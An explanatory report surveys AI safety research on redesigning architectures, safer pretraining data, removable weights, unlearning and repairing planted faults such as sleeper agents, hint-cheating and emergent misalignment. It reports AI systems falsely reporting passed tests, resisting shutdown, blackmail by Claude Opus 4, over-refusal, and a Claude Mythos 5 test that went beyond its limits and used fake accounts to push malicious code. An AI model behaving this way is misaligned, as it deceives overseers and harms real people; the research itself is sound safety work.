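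The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are poor. Models can notice a mistake and go back, and reinforcement learning strengthens this habit. Agents also run their code and read the error messages. If every mistake were permanent, they could not finish the long jobs they now complete routinely. The formula also describes accidental errors, whereas an agent that falsely reports a passed test may be doing what its training rewarded.

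LeCun's stronger argument is that an ordinary language model has no separate component that checks a proposed action against fixed limits before the model acts. Training only makes bad outputs less likely, so an unusual prompt may still produce one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those that score best. Engineers would permanently fix part of the scoring.

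Bengio and Russell would have trouble accepting LeCun's proposed design as safe, since it is a planner with objectives. Russell considers giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise the original mistake, while LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Russell said in his talk that he agreed with LeCun on "one thing", that language models may be a detour on the way to human-level AI. All three object to the present design, but they agree much less on what should replace it.

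### Whether any good planner would do the same

The most serious problem with replacing the current design to avoid instrumental goals is that the new design could have them too. If survival and control help with almost any goal, they help a planner of any design. A company could spend years replacing the transformer and end up with another network that resists being switched off.

Russell proposes leaving the machine unsure of its objective. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview, he argued that a machine certain of its objective will keep pursuing it whatever people say. If the machine knows it may have misunderstood what people want, it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. That reason weakens as the machine grows more certain, even if it is wrong.

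Bengio proposes building a system with no goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, or what a system can do in the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* adds that predicting what an agent will do is different from being an agent. A predictor need not share the agent's goals, just as a seismologist can forecast an earthquake without wanting it to happen.

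In principle this avoids the problem, because a system that isn't trying to achieve anything has no reason to preserve itself. But customers are paying for agents. When Robert Wiblin raised this with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio replied that a predictor could first serve as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm so that the system can block it. The next step in his research programme is to design an agent on the same principles.

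The guardrail is a sensible idea, but it is a patch, since the company would keep its existing model and add a better filter. An agent built on the predictor would be a real replacement. It would need a goal, but the goal would be explicit, so people could read and change it. Bengio still has to show that acting on the goal won't bring back the pressure to stay in operation and gain control.

### Known faults against an untried design

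A new design would start without the track record that supporters of patching current models rely on. Russell admitted in 2024 that his side was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy its product.

A track record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common faults, though. If a developer runs a system $n$ times without a disaster, and the runs are independent and typical of future use, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. A million clean runs are compatible with about three disasters per million, which is far too many for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. Future use is also unlikely to resemble past runs, because each new model is more capable and people give it more authority.

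The main attraction of a new design is that its structure could support a sound argument for its safety, even in cases nobody has tested. So far, this benefit is mostly unrealized. The possibility seems to justify building alternatives and testing them alongside current models, but not moving hundreds of millions of people to an untested system next year.

### Bengio's appeal to researchers

Bengio doesn't seem to expect the frontier companies to make the change themselves. In October 2026 he published an open letter to AI researchers on the news site Transformer, headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He wrote that "none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely", and that their safety work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time.

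Bengio asked sympathetic researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to leave, and named LawZero as a place that needs them. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But if he thought either company was about to adopt a new training objective, he would presumably want those researchers to stay and help.

The letter is partly a recruitment notice, so it is better evidence of what Bengio expects than of what the companies will do. Its advice also works against his own plan, because the guardrail, his nearest practical step, protects the public only if the companies running the agents agree to install it, and the employees most likely to argue for that are the ones he is asking to leave.

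## The case for retraining from scratch with safer data

Bengio's argument starts from what a model picks up by imitating text. A developer can accept that premise and still keep the transformer and next-token prediction, but change the text. Proponents of this middle position would retrain from random weights, using much the same network and training code, with pretraining data chosen partly for safety.

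Advocates of retraining argue that post-training comes too late. The base model has already learned whatever was in its data, and further training mostly teaches it not to show what it learned. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) sums this up as "alignment is not unlearning". Deliberate unlearning usually fails too, because a little more training brings the knowledge back. A model that never learned harmful material should be much harder to misuse.

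Researchers have tried four ways of training a safer model from scratch: leaving dangerous text out of the training data, adding text that teaches good conduct, confining dangerous knowledge to weights they can delete, and correcting a finished model, then training a new network to copy it.

### Leaving dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and measured this with harmless stand-in questions about virology, genetics and laboratory technique.

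Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these words go straight into the training data, and more than 90% of documents did. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then reads the rest and rejects the dangerous ones. Because the classifier sees so few documents, it used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. (The researchers could afford to be stricter. For the main part of pretraining they threw out everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of documents, and used the classifier only in the final stage of one version.)

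The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards had survived. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, but it made no difference to the filtered models. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

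O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for an attacker who already has the chips and the code, but they think good training data would be harder to get. Their biology text and questions came from a larger benchmark that also covers cybersecurity, and they note that the whole benchmark cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant biology paper before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. This is a serious limit for agents, which can search the web for what they don't know. A company could also make use of it by keeping the withheld material in a database open only to vetted users.

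Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared models trained with and without it. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing scores 25%, which they report as a 33% cut relative to chance. Performance on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The result is weak evidence about frontier models because the unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore that knowledge.

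Of their classifiers, the one that did best on specially written test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on everything. When they used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data got slightly *better* at the dangerous questions. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

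Mistakes like these may matter more as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a roughly constant number of bad documents can influence a model of any size. Catching nearly all of them means losing a lot of harmless text. The paper reports that the classifier in O'Brien's study caught 98% of hazardous biology, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, explores a finer filter that works on single tokens instead of whole documents.

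Even a perfect data filter might not make a model safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model could combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a dangerous synthesis, although neither subject is dangerous on its own.

### Adding text that teaches good conduct

Filtering out unsafe data can make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues scored web text for safety and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on only the safest part. They gave it ordinary safety training, then trained it on maths problems, and then sent it harmful requests. It complied with 43.8% of them, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on all the text. They attribute this to the filtered model never encountering dangerous material and so not learning how to respond to it.

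They had more success when they rewrote the unsafe text. They added their changes one at a time:

1. They rewrote mildly and moderately unsafe pages to explain the subject with care. A page of postcards of lynchings, for example, became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The compliance rate fell to 33.6%.
2. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal, with reasons. The rate fell to 25.1%.
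3. They turned those refusals into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. The rate fell to 20.0%.
4. They scattered a warning marker through unsafe text during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. With the marker, the rate fell to 8.4%.

Introducing the marker only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, so the timing seems to matter. Immediately after pretraining, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary model and 11% on the safety-pretrained one. Safety training then brought both rates close to zero, so a developer who tested the models only at that stage would have concluded that safety pretraining made no difference. The difference reappeared after the maths training.

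The improvement may not hold up against a determined attacker, though. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of Maini's models and found that the variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers could also get past the safeguards by filling the prompt with examples.

Refusing to write malware is also different from being honest with one's developer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to honesty by varying the text about AI in the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added about 1% of invented text. These articles, lectures and stories showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

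The researchers then described a situation and asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developer's goals or secretly to the AI's own. Some questions covered the same situations as the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write those documents. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

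| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it helped in situations the documents hadn't covered. When the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples still chose badly less often than the ordinary one, 9% of the time compared with 34%. The extra documents lowered average performance across seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

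After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AI did better than the ordinary one, so bad text does not simply lead to bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily correct behaviour that is common in a model's earlier training data.

These results are multiple-choice answers, and a model that picks the honest option in a written question might not be honest ten hours into a coding job. But Anthropic's fix for a model's blackmail, which used similar stories of well-behaved AIs, did change how the model acted in simulated work.

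That repair also raises the question of whether retraining from scratch is necessary, because Anthropic used the stories *after* pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. If that holds for larger models, a developer who wants better behavior could resume training from a late checkpoint and keep most of the original pretraining.

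*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), from China Mobile's Jiutian Research, applies the idea of safer pretraining data to a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters. The team attaches notes to training documents, giving facts such as the date and source, along with the text's reasoning, purpose and intended readers. The notes come before the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In post-training, the team rewards factual accuracy, safety, correct format and helpfulness.

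The finished model matches or beats several well-known Chinese models on most of about 20 safety tests. Its clearest lead is on Chinese safety knowledge, where it scores 97.8, compared with 88.7 for the next best model. Its results on agent tasks are mixed. It scores 70.0 on one test, compared with 48.1 for the best model of similar size, but 63.1 on another, compared with 84.5 for the best.

None of this shows what the notes contributed to safety, because Feng and colleagues also changed post-training and did not train a second model from scratch without the notes. Their one comparison in pretraining began with an already trained model and measured general knowledge rather than safety. Several competing models also score above 95 on many of the safety tests. Feng and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can add the notes at any stage without retraining from scratch, which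 supports using the notes but not starting again.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights

Filtering virology out of a model's training data makes that knowledge unavailable to every user, including people who develop vaccines. A company could train a second model for vetted laboratories, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost prohibitive for frontier models. With gradient routing, a company could instead train one network and delete part of it later.

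After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would help the network predict that text. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on the subject of the text. Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small group, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, reserved for dangerous knowledge, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. Training then works like this:

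- For text labelled dangerous, they compute the whole gradient but set the part for $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ to zero, so only the reserved weights learn.
- For text labelled safe, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For text without a reliable label, they train all the weights as usual.
- After training, they set $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$, which deletes the knowledge.

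Dangerous text without a label adds little dangerous knowledge to the rest of the network. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. In a test where the "dangerous" subject was Spanish, a small model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

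The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general performance, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. Retraining the model to its old level of biology knowledge took 350 steps, the same as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 50 for a standard unlearning method. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

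Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) took this further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a separate group of neurons, or module, for each dangerous subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Since each module can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and fine-tuning on malicious data did not easily restore the lost knowledge. When the researchers withheld the labels from half the data, their method worked better than filtering.

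They repeated the test at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and the method performed about as well as filtering at every size. Producing five versions of a model this way took a fifth of the computing power that five filtered models would need. A company that wants only one version would not save computing power this way.

Deleting the virology module also reduced virology performance more in larger models, compared with full models of the same size, which is encouraging. But the larger models were still better at virology after the deletion than the smaller ones. Roland and colleagues measured performance by how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help someone make a pathogen.

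The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any production Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Copying a corrected model into a fresh network

A developer that already has a dangerous model may be able to recover some of its investment. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they trained both models on some Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster because it still had its knowledge of Korean, even though it had stopped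 using it.

A network with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So copying transfers a model's behavior without the abilities it has stopped using.

The developer first applies standard unlearning to suppress the model's dangerous ability, then trains a fresh network to match the resulting model's predictions on ordinary text. This text needs no labels, so the developer only has to label enough examples for the unlearning step, about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

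A cheaper version damages the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to destroy. Nothing changes when $\alpha = 0$, and the network is random again when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The developer then repairs the damage by training the network to copy the suppressed model. More damage makes the dangerous ability harder to recover but takes longer to repair.

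At its strongest setting, this method matched full retraining on perfectly filtered data in resisting relearning, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. That figure comes from small models trained on languages and arithmetic. It also excludes the computing power used to train the original model, so the method saves computing power only for a developer that would otherwise have to retrain.

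The largest test used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The method made weapons-related knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

Developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and adding an unlearning step first would cost them little. The method is less obviously useful for a fault like the billing agent's false reports. The new network learns to imitate whatever the old one still does, so if the correction missed some false reports, the new network would probably learn to make them too.

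### What the methods cost and how far they have scaled

| Method | What it changes | Computing cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Dangerous knowledge | A full pretraining run plus less than 1% | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Text that teaches conduct | Choices and refusals | About 1% more text in Tice's study, over the whole run or only its last tenth | 6.9 billion; 35 billion for JT-Safe-V2, without a comparison from scratch |
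| Removable weights | Dangerous knowledge | A full pretraining run plus 5% or 6% | 5 billion |
| Distillation into a fresh or damaged network | Dangerous knowledge and skills | 60% to 80% of a full run, after paying for the original | About 2 billion |

The cost estimates leave out the work of labelling and writing text, such as the 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages that Maini and colleagues generated. The estimates also assume that the methods cost proportionally the same in a much larger model, which nobody has shown.

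All of these models are small by frontier standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 550 billion tokens, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model had 15.1 trillion in pretraining alone, about 27 times as many. A bigger model might be better able than a 6.9-billion-parameter one to infer a missing fact from things it does know. The results with removable weights give some reason for optimism about scale, but 5 billion parameters is still far fewer than a frontier model has.

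Filtering looks cheap for a developer that already plans to pretrain a new base model, because it adds less than 1% to the computing bill. Replacing a working base model early just to filter its data is a much harder decision, since the developer would have to pay for a pretraining run it had not planned. Several frontier developers had said by 2025 that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

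### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous motives

The main objection to safer data is that it solves the wrong problem. Bengio worries about systems that deceive people and seek control, and a model can do both without having been trained on virology textbooks.

O'Brien and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model trained without the details of a laboratory procedure will have trouble inferring them. Tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts. A developer cannot isolate a few hundred documents that teach a model to lie, because lies appear in novels, court records and ordinary emails.

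The experiments mostly support this distinction. Training on only the safest text made Maini's model more willing to help with harmful requests, but removing text about AI reduced bad choices in Tice's study from 45% to 31%. Chen and colleagues suggest going further and filtering out papers that explain how an AI could deceive its developers or cheat in training. That would treat deception partly as a skill, which seems reasonable for elaborate schemes but less so for a false test report.

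The objection is weaker against adding good examples, which had a large effect on the models' choices. But those models had been through only supervised fine-tuning and a simple form of training on pairs of better and worse answers. They had not gone through weeks of reinforcement learning with rewards for completed tasks, the stage where Bengio expects much of the trouble to start.

There is good reason to agree with him that bad behaviour can start there. The agent in OpenAI's boat-racing game didn't learn to cheat from the internet, and training with a faulty grader could lead the billing agent to make false reports even if its pretraining data contained only examples of honesty. Anthropic's researchers did not expect their stories and ethical advice to prevent this.

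Better pretraining could still make this less likely. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors a model already tries, and a model that seldom tries to fake a test will seldom be rewarded for it. Anthropic found in a small model that the benefits of its stories lasted through later reinforcement learning. They might not last through a long run with a faulty grader, since even a rare trick can quickly become common once it is rewarded.

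Researchers could settle much of this by pretraining two models that differ only in their data about AI, putting both through the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a grader that both can fool, and counting how often each one cheats. None of these studies made that comparison. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on JT-Safe-V2, but had no matching model pretrained on ordinary data.

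For now, the case for retraining from scratch is strongest for dangerous knowledge, because filtering it out of the training data clearly lasts longer than the usual repairs to a finished model. The case is weaker for behavior, because the best results so far come from text that developers can add late in pretraining or afterwards. A developer who retrained from scratch would still have to fix the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

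## Whether fixes made after training remove unsafe behaviour

People who want to retrain models and people who want new designs agree that fixes made after training usually hide unsafe behaviour rather than remove it. The case for discarding a working base model depends largely on this claim, because if it is true, a fixed model may still have faults that could return at a bad moment.

Suppressed behaviour is still available to a model under some conditions. If training has removed the behaviour, the model would have to learn it again. Either kind of model can get a perfect score on the test that exposed the fault, so researchers have to change the conditions and test again. They mostly do so in four ways:

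- They put a trigger in the prompt, such as a phrase that used to set the behaviour off.
- They train the model a little more and see whether the behaviour returns.
- They give the model a different kind of task.
- They check whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

Suppose the developer of the billing agent trains it to report broken tests honestly, and the false reports disappear. They might return when a customer insists in its instructions that the tests must pass, or after the developer trains the agent on spreadsheets next month. The agent might also report tests honestly but still claim to have checked invoices it never opened.

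A model can lose a fact altogether, but no fix can remove its ability to file a false report, because any model that can write English can write "all tests passed". Training can only make the model less likely to do so. Fixes for unsafe conduct are therefore better judged by how hard it is to bring the behaviour back than by whether the model is still capable of it.

### Facts that come back

The clearest evidence concerns knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an exact definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization, which happened in 1948. If unlearning has really removed that date from a model, its weights should look just as they would if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols, removal means that

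$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ is the weights afterwards. $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it. Earlier tests often retrained a model on the very facts it was supposed to have forgotten, which left it unclear whether the model had remembered them or simply learned them again. The new test avoids this problem:

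1. Choose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 of them).
4. Ask about the remaining fifth (157).

The retraining doesn't include any of the facts tested in the last step, so if the model gets them right more often than it would by guessing, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

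Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tried three methods of unlearning. One reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts, so that the model gets worse at predicting them, and trains normally on other text. Another, called RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity when it reads about the unwanted subject. The third trains the model on wrong answers. The main results include only models whose accuracy on other subjects fell by 5% or less. Deeb and Roger then calculated

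$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. This held for historical dates, general academic knowledge and questions about hazardous subjects. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

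Unlearning did much better in one experiment, in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented names and birthdays and then tried to make it forget them. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, while the third, RMU, failed again. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two successful methods can't have left much to recover.

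The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which later training can easily reverse. They tested only one set of invented facts, and the result may not apply to habits, but it suggests that how easily training removes something depends on when the model learned it. A fault introduced in post-training, such as GPT-4o's flattery, may be easier to train away than one that came with the base model. Studies that teach a model something in order to remove it may therefore overestimate how well removal works.

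### Unlearning since 2024

Other researchers soon found that knowledge a model had been trained to forget could return by accident. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that rewording a question, or putting five worked examples in front of it, could raise a model's accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Training the model on unrelated data restored nearly all of its original performance.

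The evidence on unrelated data has since become mixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods from the same family as RMU and found that irrelevant training examples did not restore the forgotten knowledge. However, a small number of relevant examples restored it completely, and training on biology could also restore forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents, whether the knowledge returns may depend on how closely those documents relate to the forbidden subject.

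Newer methods hold up somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to models that seemed to have forgotten equally well. Retraining recovered less when the paper's own technique was added to an existing method, on both datasets in that comparison. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of what they had forgotten. With the best combination of methods, the forgotten material was afterwards nearly as hard to extract as from a model that had never seen it.

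That is progress, but retraining on 1% of a dataset is a mild test. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested unlearning methods by fine-tuning a model of about 7 billion parameters for 200 steps, with eight examples per step. None of the methods, including the paper's own, withstood this. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

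The same paper offers a practical workaround. Developers can save the change that unlearning makes to the weights and add it again after every round of further training. This takes little work, and a fix that wears off is tolerable if the developer can renew it. But the method works only while the developer controls the weights, which includes when customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service. Once the public has downloaded a model, nobody can make the people who have it reapply the change.

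Frontier developers seem to accept most of this. The Frontier Model Forum says people may be able to reverse unlearning with modest effort, and a model may also infer what was removed from related facts it still has. Safety training has a similar weakness against misuse. People keep finding prompts that get round it, so developers have to keep responding.

### Misbehaviour planted on purpose

Testing whether a fix has removed an unsafe behaviour is harder, partly because researchers rarely know where the behaviour came from. They often get around this by deliberately training a model, called a "model organism", to show some fault that they can then study under controlled conditions. The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained deceptive models whose behaviour persisted through safety training.

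In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026), He, Jiang and colleagues planted two very different faults and compared several ways of training them out. The study is among the most careful tests so far of whether such repairs last.

To create one fault, the researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the 2,000 training examples contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen option E, or a line of code from the supposed grader. These examples then gave the hinted answer. The researchers measured how often a model switched to the hinted answer on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3%.

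They then tried to repair the model with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that had similar hints but honest reasoning and correct answers. The cheating rate fell to 5.9%. To test whether the repair would last, they gave the repaired model two kinds of further training. The rate rose to 11.1% after 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning unrelated to the hints, and to 35.5% after 2,000 examples of the original cheating.

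The larger figure is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because 2,000 examples of cheating might have taught the model to cheat even if the repair had removed the old habit completely. About the same number of bad examples had brought the original model to 70.3%, which is twice as high. If the training runs are comparable, the repair gave the model some resistance to this kind of training.

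The smaller number is more worrying for a developer because the rate nearly doubled even though the reasoning examples didn't teach cheating. Frontier developers keep training their models after each fix, so a fix that passes its test could be noticeably weaker three months later, even if nobody made a mistake. The obvious precaution is to rerun the old tests after every later stage of training.

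GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints 26.1% of the time before He and colleagues modified it, so the experiment also provides evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. The repair lowered the rate well below 26.1%, and it was still below that level after the unrelated training. So ordinary post-training can reduce a habit that came with the model, and some of the reduction can last.

### A repair that starts from bad answers

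He and colleagues also propose a better method. Previous work had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model learns to start well, but it gets little practice at recovering once it has started badly. Their method, PEARL, supplies that practice:

1. Collect bad answers from the faulty model.
2. Cut each answer off at a random point.
3. Have the model under repair continue several times from that point, and also answer the same question several times from the beginning.
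4. Reward continuations that end in the right answer and penalise those that end in the planted one.

PEARL is a version of GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others in its group. In PEARL, all attempts in a group start from the same point. Otherwise, the easy cases, where the model starts afresh and usually behaves well, would dominate the hard ones, where it continues from a bad beginning. PEARL trains the model only on its own continuation, so the model never learns to produce the bad beginning.

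PEARL reduced the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B to 2.0%. The rate rose to 4.1% after training on the unrelated reasoning examples and to 21.8% after training on 2,000 examples of cheating. PEARL did better than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure for this model. But on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the effect of ordinary fine-tuning lasted longer when the model was then trained on many cheating examples.

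Reversing the training on the bad examples cut the cheating rate of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to 0.6%, the lowest of any method. But the model had stopped following hints because it had more or less stopped answering, and its accuracy on questions with hints was 0.7%. A developer that looked only at the cheating rate would have chosen this method, even though it was the worst one tested.

### A fault with no obvious trigger

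The other planted fault had no hint to set it off. Betley and colleagues had earlier discovered that a model trained on insecure computer code can start to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Such a model might, for instance, suggest taking expired medicines to a user who says they are bored. Using GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues reproduced this effect. Their model answered eight open-ended prompts 100 times each, and 29.5% of its answers were harmful.

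This case is closer to what a frontier developer faces, because the developer can't simply write examples that target the trigger. The researchers instead used 500 general examples of safe behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on them reduced the rate of harmful answers to 3.83%, but the rate rose to 7.21% after training on 2,000 more examples of insecure code and to 14.82% after 18,000. PEARL reduced the rate to 1.02%, and it stayed below 2% even after the 18,000 examples. Later training on ordinary reasoning made little difference to either repair.

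This result is hard to explain if post-training can only hide a problem, as some critics of patching claim. Insecure code had created the fault, but a large amount of it did not bring the fault back after the repair. The repair also used general examples, so it cannot have worked by memorising one trigger.

The result has limits. A separate AI model both graded the answers and supplied PEARL's reward, so the repaired model could have learned to score well with that grader. He et al. tested this by using different graders. The repaired model is also small, and the researchers knew what was wrong with it before they started. They had planted the fault by fine-tuning. If Deeb and Roger are right that such changes are shallow, a fault that developed during months of pretraining could be harder to remove.

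Nobody knows whether planted faults are easier or harder to remove than natural ones. Researchers can design a planted fault to survive training, which makes it unusually hard to remove, or add it in a quick fine-tuning run, which may make it unusually easy to remove. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that experiments on some models fit the idea that post-training changes how a model responds more easily than what it knows. The survey adds that these experiments do not establish that post-training changes only a model's style, or that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

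Developers can also try to prevent this kind of spread when they train on the bad data. In "inoculation prompting", they train with an added instruction that calls for bad behaviour, such as one telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. They hope the model will connect the bad code with the instruction and behave normally without it. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the method preserved the model's general accuracy on ordinary questions, but the model still followed planted hints at a high rate in a separate test. The method also takes more work than a patch, because the developer has to repeat the training that caused the fault.

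### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A repair may also fail to carry over from conversation to agent tasks, which was Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail by Claude Opus 4. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of AI agents, starts with the hypothesis that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents. It cites Plaut (2026), who found that safety training in agents survived later training for helpfulness. This suggests that repairs can last, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness worked differently for agents than for chatbots. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that models trained to reason at length about safety tended to refuse too much in conversation, yet could still obey instructions planted in the material they were working on.

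An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's actions can differ greatly from its answers. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

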